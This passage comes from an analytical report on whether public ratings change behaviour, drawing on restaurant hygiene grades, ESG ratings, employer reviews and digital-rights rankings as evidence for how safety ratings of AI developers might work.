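In a reply with the same title as the re-analysis, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, which would make those counties a poor comparison group. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) wrote in their response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, that Jin and Leslie had also conceded that results from the corrected model were "more trustworthy".

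The cards are unlikely to have had such a wide effect. Handan-Nader and Ho point out that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began in 1994, well before anyone had proposed the cards. The supposed effect also appears at full strength across the region in the first quarter of 1998, even though Jin and Leslie's own data show that restaurants in Los Angeles spent about 85% of that quarter without a card, because inspectors had not reached them yet.

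However, the re-analysis doesn't rule out that the cards affected health. One of its estimates, based on data from 1993 to 2009 with Southern California as the comparison, is that compulsory cards reduced food-related admissions by about 8%, but the plausible range runs from an 18% fall to a 4% rise. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the better designs could miss even a substantial effect.

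It is hard to show that hygiene grades reduce hospital admissions because a few outbreaks account for most of them. In 2014, one outbreak linked to a poultry company put about 190 Californians in hospital, nearly a fifth of the state's usual yearly total. Serious accidents with AI are rarer still, so it would be even harder to show that safety grades prevent them.

### Cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors

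Inspection scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more lenient. The hospital data seemed to show that cleaner kitchens explained the rise. Without those data, it is much less clear how much hygiene improved.

Jin and Leslie found strong signs that inspectors were lenient. Before the grade cards, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a large spike at 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a smaller one at 80. Restaurants may have aimed for 90, since a higher score earned them the same card. But Jin and Leslie think it much more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of a higher grade, perhaps because they felt bad about driving away its customers.

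Rounding up at the cutoff would explain little of the 4.4-point rise. Suppose scores would otherwise have followed a bell curve with an average of 83 and an SD of 11.3, close to the real figures just before the cards. About a sixth of restaurants would score between 85 and 89. If inspectors raised all of them to 90, by three points on average, the overall average would rise by only half a point. The rest must come from cleaner kitchens, more generous scoring of all restaurants, or errors in the estimate.

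Jin and Leslie argued that the fall in hospital admissions was too large to be explained by customers switching to cleaner restaurants, so the restaurants themselves must have improved. This argument depended on the cards having caused the fall. They also estimated that eating at home had become safer by about as much as eating out, and attributed this to supermarkets, which also got grade cards. In hindsight, safer eggs could also explain this, and because this part of the analysis used data only from Los Angeles, it couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

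The better evidence is that points lost for problems with the buildings' toilets, ventilation, walls and lighting fell by 19%. An inspector who ignores a missing ventilation hood risks embarrassment when a colleague visits and reports it, so leniency is less likely to explain this fall. But the category also includes soap dispensers and dirty walls, which are easier to overlook, and better lighting may do little to prevent food poisoning. Restaurants probably became somewhat cleaner, since they had a good financial reason to, but nobody knows by how much.

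Other cities have had similar trouble with their inspectors. Daniel Ho, who led the re-analysis, had earlier studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). He found uniform grade inflation in San Diego. The main problem in New York was that inspectors scored too differently for the grades to be reliable. Grading also distorted how the city used its inspectors.

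Because of this kind of noise, one inspection predicts the next poorly, and a kitchen close to a cutoff can easily get the wrong grade. If inspectors' errors have an SD of 5 points, a kitchen that deserves an 88 has about a one in three chance of getting an A, and one that deserves a 92 has the same chance of not getting one.

More inspections would reduce this noise, but they would not correct leniency that all inspectors share. To detect that, a rater needs a check independent of its usual graders, such as having outsiders re-grade a sample of old and new cases without knowing which are which. A rater of AI developers could do this more easily than a health department because it can keep the documents it graded, whereas nobody can now inspect a kitchen as it was in 1997.

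## Environmental and social ratings of companies

Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct resemble AI safety ratings more closely than any of the earlier cases do. Outside raters score large firms on many kinds of conduct, largely from public documents, and can't fine anyone. In finance, these environmental and social ratings are called ESG ratings, for environmental, social and governance, where governance means how a company's board and managers run it.

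ESG ratings have a much wealthier audience than AI safety ratings. By 2020, 3,038 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets had promised to use ESG information in their decisions, according to *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022). Investors pay for the ratings, so ESG agencies lack the incentive to rate generously that credit raters had when bond issuers paid them.

### How much the raters disagree

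Berg and colleagues compared the ratings that six leading agencies gave the same 924 firms in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Creditworthiness has a clear meaning, the chance that a borrower will default, and companies have long reported their finances to common standards. People don't agree on what good conduct means, and companies have a lot of freedom over what to report about it.

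If two raters measure the same quality with unrelated and equally large errors, the correlation between their scores equals the share of variation in each rater's scores that comes from differences in quality. An average correlation of 0.54 would therefore mean that only a little over half of the variation in ESG ratings reflects quality. A firm that scores 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above average with one agency would be expected to score about 0.8 SD above average with another, and would have about a one in six chance of scoring below average there.

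The true reliability could be lower than that, because agencies read many of the same company reports and may make the same mistakes. It could also be higher, because agencies set out to measure somewhat different things, which lowers the correlation between their ratings even if each agency measures what it intends to accurately.

Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope is the set of attributes that a rater considers. One agency may count lobbying and another ignore it.
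- Measurement is how a rater judges an attribute. One agency may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- Weight is how much each attribute counts towards the overall rating.

To find out why the agencies' ratings disagreed, the researchers sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and corruption. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category, then estimated the weights that best reproduced its overall rating. Differences in how agencies measured the same category accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in which categories they included for 38%, and differences in how they weighted the categories for 6%.

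Getting the agencies to agree on weights would therefore achieve little, even though their weights are very different. None of the three most important categories for Moody's is among the top three for KLD, a pioneering American agency. Raters of AI developers might likewise gain more from checking that they would judge the same evidence alike than from debating how much each domain should count.

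The split between scope and measurement is less certain because it depends on how broad the categories are. Sustainalytics has 21 indicators for supply chains and S&P Global has three. If these cover different problems, some of what the study counts as measurement is really scope. However, the results were similar when the researchers used a different set of categories.

The table gives some of the correlations. Those for overall ESG ratings and their three dimensions are averages over all pairs of agencies.

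| What the agencies rated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code of conduct | 0.92 |
| Whether different people are chair and chief executive | 0.59 |
| Overall ESG rating | 0.54 |
| Environmental dimension | 0.53 |
| Social dimension | 0.42 |
| Energy | 0.38 |
| Water | 0.36 |
| Governance dimension | 0.30 |

Raters' scores on whether a company's chair is also its chief executive had a correlation of 0.59, which is low for a fact that anyone can look up. Sustainalytics' and Moody's ratings on lobbying were negatively correlated, so firms that Sustainalytics rated well tended to do badly with Moody's.

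The agencies agreed more on the environment as a whole than on water or energy, probably because some errors cancel out when a rater adds up many categories. If AI safety ratings work the same way, a developer's overall grade is more reliable than its grade in any one domain.

Some rating errors do not cancel out. Berg and colleagues found that a firm with a high score in one category was more likely to score highly in every other category rated by the same agency. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the firm and category being rated. An analyst who admires a company may be interpreting ambiguous evidence in its favour in every category, and this error could easily recur in every edition. A rater of AI developers could reduce the problem by having different reviewers grade each domain.

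Disagreement also weakens the incentive to improve. A company that cleans up its supply chain may get a better rating from one agency but not from another, so its managers may decide the work isn't worth doing. An investor could average all six ratings. With r = 0.54, the formula for averaging editions gives a reliability of about 0.88 if the agencies' errors are independent.

Forcing the agencies to agree would be a worse solution. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that standardising ESG ratings would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. They believe the ratings contain real information despite the noise, especially about how ESG scores relate to share returns. But a rating can be related to returns without measuring conduct well.

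### Whether the ratings reflect pollution

Pollution allows a more direct test of ratings, because the US government collects data on it. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared this data with KLD's environmental ratings, which list "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. The concerns summarized a company's past environmental performance fairly well. Companies with more concerns also had slightly more pollution and more breaches of regulations in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or breaches.

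This may be because KLD's concerns include things that leave a record, such as regulatory trouble and substantial emissions, while its strengths include a company's communications and recycling. If so, an AI developer's documented failures might be more informative than its published good practices. Chatterji and colleagues also found signs that KLD was not making the best use of public data, so its ratings could have been more accurate without companies disclosing more.

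### Whether poorly rated firms cleaned up

KLD extended its ratings to all of the 1,000 largest listed American companies in 2001, and to the next 2,000 in 2003. KLD added companies in order of size, so they could not volunteer or stay out because of their records.

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used this expansion to study how companies reacted. Chatterji and Toffel expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. Newly rated firms with a poor rating did tend to cut their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated firms, according to *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015).

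Some emissions cuts cost very little. Sharkey and Bromley list examples from companies' reports to the government. A chemicals firm had supervisors walk round every four hours to look for leaks, and an electronics firm emitted less lead after it began changing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. Managers who had never looked closely at emissions might find several cuts like these within a year of a bad rating.

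Regression to the mean could also explain why companies improve after a poor rating. If a company gets a poor first rating because of a chemical spill that year, its emissions will probably fall the next year anyway. Comparing it with unrated firms doesn't solve the problem, because those firms hadn't necessarily just had a bad year.

KLD's expansion to more firms doesn't separate the effect of a poor rating from the effect of the record that led to it. KLD chose the added firms by size but rated them on their recent records. An ideal study would compare poorly rated firms with unrated firms that would have received equally poor ratings.

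Sharkey and Bromley studied the same expansion using 252 firms between 2000 and 2004. They compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms but not the effect of one bad year. Like Chatterji and Toffel, they adjusted for whether a firm's emissions per dollar of sales were above its industry's median. This adjustment helps only a little because it treats a firm just above the median the same as one at ten times the median.

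In one study, rated firms cut emissions more than unrated firms, whether their ratings were poor, neutral or good. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes this as a response to being rated, whatever the rating. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the cuts at firms with neutral or good ratings. If anything, firms that got a good rating because of a lucky year should have polluted more afterwards.

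But other causes could explain them. Bigger companies entered the ratings first, and the study adjusts for time only with a straight-line trend. If large listed companies came under extra pressure to cut pollution around 2001, for example, the resulting cuts could look like an effect of the ratings. The evidence that ratings reduced pollution is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence that an F improved test scores in Florida's schools.

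The reductions were probably real rather than a result of gaming. American law requires factories in the relevant industries to report toxic emissions, and the government inspects sites and can fine those that fail to report properly. Sharkey and Bromley also give a second argument, which isn't convincing. Logged emissions among rated firms in their sample fell by 66.7% between 2001 and 2004, while the share with a good rating fell from 11.5% to 4.7%, and they argue that the opposite should have happened if companies had been improving their ratings without polluting less. But KLD added many smaller companies in 2003, which alone could have lowered average emissions among rated firms.

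### Firms whose competitors were rated

Sharkey and Bromley's main question was whether firms cut their emissions as KLD rated more of their competitors. They identified competitors by how similar companies' product descriptions were in official filings.

There are several reasons to expect this. Ratings make it easier for a firm to see which competitors do well and to copy them. Once most of an industry is rated, investors who dislike a poorly rated firm have more alternatives. An unrated firm may also expect to be rated later and prepare for it.

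Firms with more rated competitors often had lower emissions, although this depended on the firm's own rating and on how much competition and regulation it faced. Among unrated firms, the association appeared only in highly regulated industries, perhaps because managers there were used to outside scrutiny or worried that regulators would read the ratings.

These results are associations, and the problem with timing applies here too, because the share of rated competitors rose for nearly every firm when KLD expanded. But Sharkey and Bromley adjusted for how many of a firm's competitors were large and whether those competitors were cutting their own emissions, which makes it less likely that unrated firms were simply following an industry-wide trend.

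If unrated firms also respond to ratings, studies that use them as a comparison group will underestimate the ratings' effect. This may have happened in Los Angeles with teachers whose ratings were not published. Similarly, a rating of nine AI developers might lead smaller developers to improve because they expect to be included later, and an evaluation that compared the two groups would then underestimate the rating's effect.

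### When a good rating is unwelcome

KLD also rated charitable giving. From the early 1990s, it rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity, and hoped that the others would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, two management researchers, report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies rated as generous cut their giving by about 25%, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Companies below the 1.5% threshold did not respond.

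A firm is more likely to cross the threshold in an unusually generous year, so some of the later fall in giving may be regression to the mean. This is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because Lewis and Carlos report that the gap in giving between the two groups had already lasted for many years before the ratings began.

Another weakness of the measure is that it depends on profits. If a company keeps giving $2 million while its profits rise from $100 million to $133 million, its giving falls from 2% to 1.5% of profits. Rising profits would explain the drop among generous companies only if their profits grew faster than those of less generous companies, whose figure did not fall.

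Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers were afraid of looking wasteful. The prevailing view at the time was that a company should maximise its value to shareholders, and the researchers found that analysts and institutional investors penalised companies with favourable ratings. The companies therefore had a reason to avoid the good rating itself, whereas Los Angeles's top-rated teachers may have become complacent.

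A top safety grade could be similarly unwelcome to an AI developer if investors take the grade as a sign of slow releases and unnecessary costs. Publishing a rating helps only if its readers want more of what it measures, or if the company's managers care about their reputation with people who do.

### Money moved to the top-rated funds

In March 2016 the research firm Morningstar began rating about 20,000 investment funds on sustainability, from one globe to five. Ordinary investors had found a fund's sustainability difficult to judge, and the ratings gave them a simple way to compare funds. Hartzmark and Sussman (2019) used the sudden introduction of the ratings to test whether investors in American mutual funds cared about sustainability, in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*

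The ratings led investors to withdraw more than $12 billion, on balance, from funds in the lowest category and put more than $24 billion into funds in the highest. Together, these sums came to less than half a percent of the $8 trillion in the funds Hartzmark and Sussman studied. They found that investors ignored the categories in between and the details behind the globe ratings.

General Motors employees also responded to overall scores and ignored the details, and New York's heart patients seem to have responded more to an official warning than to a hospital's rank. A fund just above the cutoff for five globes would attract money, while a nearly identical fund just below it would not, so a small measurement error could make a large difference to how much money a fund attracts. If investors in AI developers behave the same way, rising from a D to a C may make no difference to a company,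 but coming first or getting an F could matter a great deal.

Investors may have chosen funds rated five globes because they expected higher returns, rather than out of concern for the environment. In Hartzmark and Sussman's experiments, people expected more sustainable funds to perform better financially, but *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* found no evidence that these funds did. Investors who chose them for higher returns might lose interest when those returns failed to appear.

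### What happened to companies' shares

Moving money between funds affects companies only indirectly. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) tracked what happened to the companies themselves after an agency changed their ratings. Of five major ESG ratings, only MSCI's explained which shares American ESG funds held. The funds therefore relied on one agency instead of averaging several ratings to reduce noise, and MSCI's ratings, along with KLD's, had the lowest correlations with the others in the 2014 comparison. That doesn't prove that MSCI is wrong, but any errors it makes will affect investment directly.

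The study's 2022 version covered 3,665 firms, 2,545 upgrades and 2,133 downgrades between 2013 and 2020, according to CXO Advisory. FaithInvest reports that ESG funds' ownership of a firm was on average 13.1% lower two years after a downgrade and 17.1% higher two years after an upgrade. These are percentages of what the funds already held, so if ESG funds owned 2% of a company, a downgrade would lead them to sell about 0.26% of its shares.

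The funds took up to two years to adjust, whereas investors who thought that a downgrade contained important news would sell at once. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel conclude that fund managers mainly use the ratings to comply with their funds' rules about what they may hold.

Share prices also responded slowly. After a downgrade, a company's shares returned 2.37% a year less than similar shares, while upgrades had a weaker positive effect, according to Altiorem's *The economic impact of ESG ratings*. It is hard to know how much of the underperformance the downgrade itself caused, because an agency may downgrade a company that has got worse, and investors might have sold its shares anyway.

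*Do Investors Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* studies ratings that changed for mechanical reasons while the companies' conduct stayed the same. When such a rating rose, ESG funds became more likely to buy the company's shares, but funds that already owned the shares did not buy more. This is good evidence that ratings themselves influence investors. It also shows that investors can reward a higher score even when conduct has not improved, which makes gaming the ratings profitable.

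In a draft paper, Bams and van der Kroft (2023) find that promised improvements in sustainability fail to materialise up to 15 years later, so investors who favour high ratings end up with companies that perform poorly. They conclude that socially responsible investors' portfolios are less sustainable than the market as a whole, and that companies can lower their cost of capital by inflating their ratings. This goes further than the evidence on pollution suggests, since KLD's concerns did contain some useful information about later conduct. But an agency that gives credit for plans can still be misled by promises that companies don't keep, and so can a rater that grades AI developers on their safety frameworks.

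All this evidence on investors comes from 2020 or earlier. Lewis and Carlos warned in 2022 that American society was becoming more polarised and that people may disagree about whether the conduct ESG agencies reward is good. The same ratings might move less money now, or drive some of it away.

### Selling shares without changing the company

Altiorem reports that Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no significant effect of ESG rating upgrades or downgrades on companies' capital spending. Companies did adjust some of their ESG practices. It is hard to tell how much of the adjustment was real improvement, because a new policy can raise a rating without changing much else. Some of it could also be regression to the mean, if a company's practices were unusually bad in the year that led to its downgrade.

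Investors can sell a company's shares without affecting what it does, because a fund that sells shares normally sells them to another investor. The company neither pays nor receives anything in the sale, and its factories and staff don't change.

In theory, selling a company's shares should still affect the company through its share price. If many investors avoid the company, the price must fall until other investors think the shares are a bargain. The company then raises less money from each new share it issues. This makes investment more expensive, so the company should either grow more slowly than its better-rated competitors or improve its conduct to win investors back.

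The effect on investment is likely to be small. Suppose investors expect a company to pay $8 a share every year and want a return of 8%, so a share costs $100. If a downgrade lowers the price by 2.37%, to $97.63, new buyers will earn 8 / 97.63, or about 8.2%, which becomes the company's cost of capital. The company would drop a project expected to return 8.1% but keep one expected to return 9%. Even if the price fell by 5%, the cost of capital would rise only to about 8.4%.

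Many large companies also pay for investment out of profits or borrowing, and rarely issue new shares. For them, the main pressure may be on managers who own shares. A chief executive with $10 million of shares would lose $237,000 if the share price fell by 2.37%. That is a reason to care about the next rating, but the loss may be smaller than the bonus for meeting a profit target.

Investors have more influence when a company needs new money. If an investor refuses to buy newly issued shares, the company raises less money unless someone else buys them. An AI developer that relies on raising large sums from investors is therefore more vulnerable to a bad rating than an established company whose existing shares are only traded between investors. Even so, a bad rating would have little effect on the developer's funding if other investors supplied the money on nearly the same terms.

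## Ratings of employers and where people choose to work

An AI developer can often replace an investor, but experienced researchers are scarce, so a safety rating might affect developers more through hiring than through share prices. Good teachers left Florida schools that were graded F, which suggests that a low rating can drive staff away. Other studies test whether ratings influence which employer people choose, and whether popular employers get better work as a result.

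Most employer ratings describe how a company treats its staff, which affects anyone who takes a job there. Ratings of social conduct or AI safety mainly describe the company's effects on other people. Someone might still refuse to work for a company with a bad safety grade, but probably for reasons of conscience or reputation rather than pay.

### Invented reputations in an online labour market

The strongest evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Employers there can reject finished work and keep it without paying, and workers can't appeal. Many workers therefore install Turkopticon, a free, volunteer-run tool that shows other workers' ratings of each employer.

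Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, created 36 employers on the site. They gave 12 of them 8 to 12 good reviews each and another 12 a similar number of bad ones, using real reviews of other employers, and left the rest unrated. Over three days, the employers took turns offering the same task for an hour at a time, paying $0.20 to list the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. They randomized the schedule and balanced it across times of day. Since the employers differed only in their ratings, any difference in how quickly they attracted workers was very likely due to the ratings.

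Employers with good ratings received work 84% faster than those with bad ratings, and unrated employers received it 36% faster than badly rated ones. These estimates exclude the last 12 hours because, on the third afternoon, a worker noticed that the accounts were similar and warned others online.

The effect was large even though many workers never saw the ratings. When the researchers asked 100 workers how they chose employers, only 55 mentioned Turkopticon. Badly rated employers got work 54% as fast as well-rated ones (1/1.84). If the 45% of workers without the tool ignored the ratings, only about a sixth of those with it were still willing to work for a badly rated employer. If just 10% of workers had used the tool and reacted the same way, good ratings would have brought in work only 9% faster than bad ones. An AI safety rating would similarly have a weaker effect if few job applicants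 read it.

Benson and colleagues also checked whether the site's real ratings were accurate. One assistant picked tasks from employers with good, bad or no ratings, and a second did the tasks without knowing the employers' ratings. The table gives the results of this audit and the first experiment.

| Employer's ratings | Speed of work in the experiment (bad = 1) | Work rejected in the audit | Hourly pay received in the audit |
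|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.84 | 1% | $2.83 |
| None | 1.36 | 4% | $1.96 |
| Bad | 1 | 7% | $1.99 |

Workers who worked only for well-rated employers would have earned about 40% more an hour, mostly because the tasks took less time. The ratings were therefore informative, even though anyone could post a review and nobody verified it. Workers preferred unrated employers to badly rated ones, although the unrated employers paid no better. Unraveling depends on people assuming the worst about an organisation when they have no information about it, which these workers evidently didn't do.

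Turkopticon broke down seven times over about a year, for around ten hours on average. The breakdowns hardly affected employers with bad ratings, presumably because the workers who used the tool were already avoiding them. Little-known employers with good ratings lost workers, while well-known ones with good ratings gained some. Without the ratings, workers seem to have chosen employers they already knew. Applicants to a famous AI developer also have a source of information besides ratings, since they can ask people who have worked there.

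Ratings also seem to matter in more ordinary job markets. Glassdoor, a website where staff review their employers, rounds each employer's average score before showing it to job seekers, so two employers with nearly identical reviews can display different ratings. A regression discontinuity analysis of applications on the job site Dice, comparing employers on either side of a rounding threshold, shows that the displayed rating affects an employer's ability to attract workers. Employers just above the threshold also post more new jobs, so a good rating may change how much a company tries to hire as well as who wants to work there.

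### Social conduct and job seekers' opinions

Research on social conduct relies more on opinions. Turban and Greening (1997), in *Corporate social performance and organizational attractiveness to prospective employees*, found that independent ratings of companies' social conduct were related to the companies' reputations and attractiveness as employers. The correlation with reputation was weak. For environmental conduct it was 0.20, so those ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in reputation.

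Even that relationship may not mean that job seekers care about good conduct. Applicants may simply prefer companies they know, and social activity, good or bad, may make companies better known. *Good deeds and misdeeds* tests this explanation and finds that familiarity completely explained the link between social conduct and attractiveness. Misdeeds could therefore make a company more attractive by making it better known.

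*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using invented job postings. The experiment, run with Brazil's largest job platform, tested how companies' ESG practices affect where talented people want to work. Job seekers rated the postings in a survey that gave them an incentive to answer honestly, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (2025).

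A follow-up by Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2025), *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, reports that highly educated, White and politically liberal job seekers had the strongest preference for ESG. Groups differed more over ESG than over any other non-pay feature of a job. AI researchers are mostly highly educated, so they may care more about an employer's conduct than the average worker. But a safety grade that attracts some of them could leave others indifferent.

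The Brazilian experiment and Turban and Greening's study both measure attitudes. Someone can rate a posting highly without applying for such a job, let alone leaving their current one. Job seekers in the experiment also received information about the employer's conduct that real applicants would have to find for themselves.

Still, companies may respond to what they believe about job seekers. Owners of Brazilian firms saw attracting and keeping talent as an important benefit of ESG, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A rating could therefore lead managers to improve even if few applicants looked at it.

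### Best-employer awards and departures

Studies of best-employer awards come closer to measuring actual job changes. Hughey's *Study: 'Best Places to Work' awards increase retention rates* (2015), a Purdue University press release, describes research by Brian Dineen and David Allen on 624 entrants to 16 "Best Places to Work" competitions between 2011 and 2013. Companies that made the list had lower staff turnover, even after the researchers allowed for earlier turnover, though each further award made less difference.

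The award itself may not cause the lower turnover. *Nowhere to grow*, by Pratt, Dineen and Wu, describes such competitions as ones that companies choose to enter, for a fee of $600 to $1,200, with a staff survey making up 75% of the score. A company whose staff have recently become happier is more likely to win, and more likely to keep them with or without an award. Adjusting for earlier turnover doesn't solve this problem, because staff may become happier before turnover falls. A comparison of companies that narrowly made the list with companies that narrowly missed it would be more convincing.

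Pratt and colleagues also studied who left 48 organisations that finished in the top 10 of their competition every year. Managers there estimated that high performers, defined as the top fifth, made up about 26% of the people who left voluntarily in 2011 and 37% in 2014. The figure barely changed at 47 other entrants that never reached the top 10, going from 33% in 2011 to 32% in 2014.

Interviews at one highly ranked financial company suggested a reason. Ambitious staff saw little chance of promotion because few people left. Some also thought the ranking made their CVs more attractive to other employers.

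Even so, top-ranked employers appear to lose fewer high performers overall, because fewer of their staff leave. About 10.5% of their staff left voluntarily each year, compared with roughly 15.7% at the other entrants. In an organisation of 1,000 people, the 2014 shares imply that a top-ranked employer would lose about 39 high performers a year (37% of 105 leavers) and one of the others about 50 (32% of 157). The shares are rough because they come from managers' own estimates.

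### How much pay a good rating is worth

Benson and colleagues estimated how much a badly rated employer would have to pay to attract workers as fast as a well-rated one. Earlier research on Mechanical Turk suggested that raising pay by 1% brings in work 0.43% faster. Closing the 84% gap in speed would therefore take a pay rise of about 195% (84 / 0.43), from $0.20 to $0.59. They estimated an unrated employer would have to pay $0.37.

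These figures depend heavily on how workers respond to pay. Benson and colleagues also cite research that puts the response at 0.06% instead of 0.43%, which would make the figure for a badly rated employer $3.00. That figure is high mainly because workers respond so little to advertised pay, and it doesn't mean that they would turn down $2.99 from a badly rated employer.

The audit gives a more believable estimate. Well-rated employers actually paid about 40% more an hour, so a worker who cared only about money should have accepted work from a badly rated employer that raised its pay by 40%. The raise needed may be somewhat higher, because a rejected task also damages a worker's record and makes it harder to get other tasks. The estimate applies to people doing short online tasks and to ratings of how employers treat them.

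In the audit, well-rated and badly rated employers both advertised about $0.28 a task, so workers in this market did not have to accept lower pay to work for a good employer. The well-rated employers could apparently have paid less and still found workers.

The 40% figure doesn't apply to social conduct, because a worker's own hourly pay doesn't rise when an employer pollutes less or tests its AI models more carefully. Comparing salaries at responsible and irresponsible companies wouldn't help either. The Brazilian research found that larger, higher-paying firms were more likely to invest in ESG, so the comparison might suggest that people are paid extra to work for responsible employers.

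An experiment with made-up job postings can estimate how much pay good conduct is worth to job seekers if it varies both pay and the employer's conduct. If good conduct raises job seekers' ratings of a posting by 0.2 points and 10% more pay raises them by 0.4, good conduct is worth about 5% of pay to the average job seeker. It can be worth more than that to a company that hires few people, because the company needs to attract only the job seekers who care most about conduct.

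The best-known pay figure from the Brazilian study measures ESG's effect on wage inequality across the whole labour market, not how much pay a worker would give up to join a responsible company. Chicago Booth's *Skilled Workers Prefer Environmentally Conscious Companies* reports the researchers' estimate that ESG increased wage differences by up to 4% compared with an economy without it, with skilled workers gaining disproportionately.

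### More applicants and better work

A good rating can attract more workers without attracting better ones. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, between 61% and 63% of submissions were free of errors whether the employer had good, bad or no ratings, although people working for well-rated employers spent longer on the task than those working for unrated ones (136 seconds against 113).

More applicants still help an employer that can choose among them. Suppose an AI developer hires the 10 applicants who do best in its interviews, and interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance. If a better rating raises the number of applicants from 100 to 184 without changing how able they are, and ability follows a bell curve, the average hire will be about 0.14 standard deviations better, a modest gain for an 84% increase in applications.

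An employer can also use the extra workers to check each other's work. Benson and colleagues calculate that if two people did each item on the receipt and a third settled any disagreement, accuracy would rise from 89% to about 97%. A well-rated employer could cover the cost by paying each person less and still get the work done faster than an unrated employer, though the lower pay might eventually damage its rating.

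There is some evidence that awards improve the quality of applicants. Dineen and Allen found that small companies reported better applicants as they won more awards. However, the companies rated their own applicants and knew whether they had won, which could have made their ratings more generous.

An employer's reputation for doing good may even lead its workers to behave worse. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* describes an experiment in which List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers. When they introduced social responsibility, 24% more workers shirked their main duties. According to Benson and colleagues, who cite a 2017 version of the paper, employers that promised to donate to charity attracted more work but also more cheating. The suggested explanation is "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere.

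It is unclear whether this would happen at an AI developer. The workers in the experiment had a job that was separate from the good cause, whereas safety researchers work on the cause itself, so shirking would undermine their reason for joining. But most of a developer's staff do other work, and a good safety grade might make some of them feel that safety is already taken care of.

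## Two transparency rankings of technology companies

Two rankings grade technology companies on how much they disclose. The Ranking Digital Rights index has scored large companies on privacy and freedom of expression since 2015, and Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers since 2023. Both award points for publishing information, so a company can raise its score by publishing what it already does. Users may learn something from that, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the company treats them better or tests its models more carefully.

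### How Ranking Digital Rights scores companies

Rebecca MacKinnon founded Ranking Digital Rights in 2013, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance, which the project joined in 2024. She had already written a book about companies' power over people's lives online. In an interview with Ranking Digital Rights, she recalled wanting a standard that would make sense to investors.

According to Kogen's *From Statistics to Stories* (2022), researchers read each company's published policies and check, for example, whether it notifies users when it removes their posts and explains why. They don't judge which posts it ought to remove. Kogen warns that the index could therefore make a company look legitimate because it is open about harmful practices.

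The top company in the first edition scored only 65%. MacKinnon called the index "a diagnostic test" like one that students take at the start of a class, according to Ranking Digital Rights. In 2018 most of the 22 ranked companies scored better than the year before, according to DW Akademie. The project used the same 35 indicators in both years, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute, so the rise can't be due to easier questions. But the European Union's new privacy law took effect in May 2018, which gave many companies another reason to rewrite their privacy policies.

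### What companies told an evaluator

Kogen studied the index's influence more directly, using internal documents and interviews. The US State Department, one of the project's funders, had required this evaluation in 2018. Of the 22 ranked companies, 15 had discussed their preliminary results with the project and 11 agreed to an interview, as did one unranked company. Eight of the 12 company interviewees said they had changed their published policies to match the index's recommendations.

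The interviews are better evidence of the index's influence than a rise in scores, because people inside the companies said what they were responding to. But companies that agree to an interview probably care more about the index than those that don't. Seven or eight of the 11 ranked companies in the interviews had made changes. If none of the other 11 had, the share among all 22 would be about a third. Some companies might also have published the same information without the index. Kogen concludes that the index had at least a limited influence on what companies disclosed, but that the extent is unclear.

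Campaigners used the index less than its founders might have hoped. Kogen interviewed people at 14 civil society organisations, and one said the data made their organisation's advice to companies, or its threats, more credible. Seven of the organisations knew about the index and thought it highly relevant but had used it only superficially. Detail can make a rating credible but also hard to use. Each edition contained more than 10,000 data points, and many interviewees wanted the project to pick out the interesting findings for them. Investors similarly ignored the details behind Morningstar's globes.

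In May 2021 the digital rights group Access Now used the results to write to the leaders of 26 ranked companies, asking each for at least one achievable improvement, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now and Ranking Digital Rights ask 26 ICT companies* (2021). A company can act on one request more easily than on a long list of scores, and anyone can later check whether it did.

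The Investor Alliance for Human Rights has also drawn on the index in talks with 21 technology companies, and 176 institutional investors with over $9.2 trillion in assets endorsed its 2021 statement on digital rights. Talking to managers might achieve more than selling shares. However, signing a statement requires little of an investor, so the signatures are weak evidence of what investors would do if a company ignored the statement.

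### Stagnation after ten years

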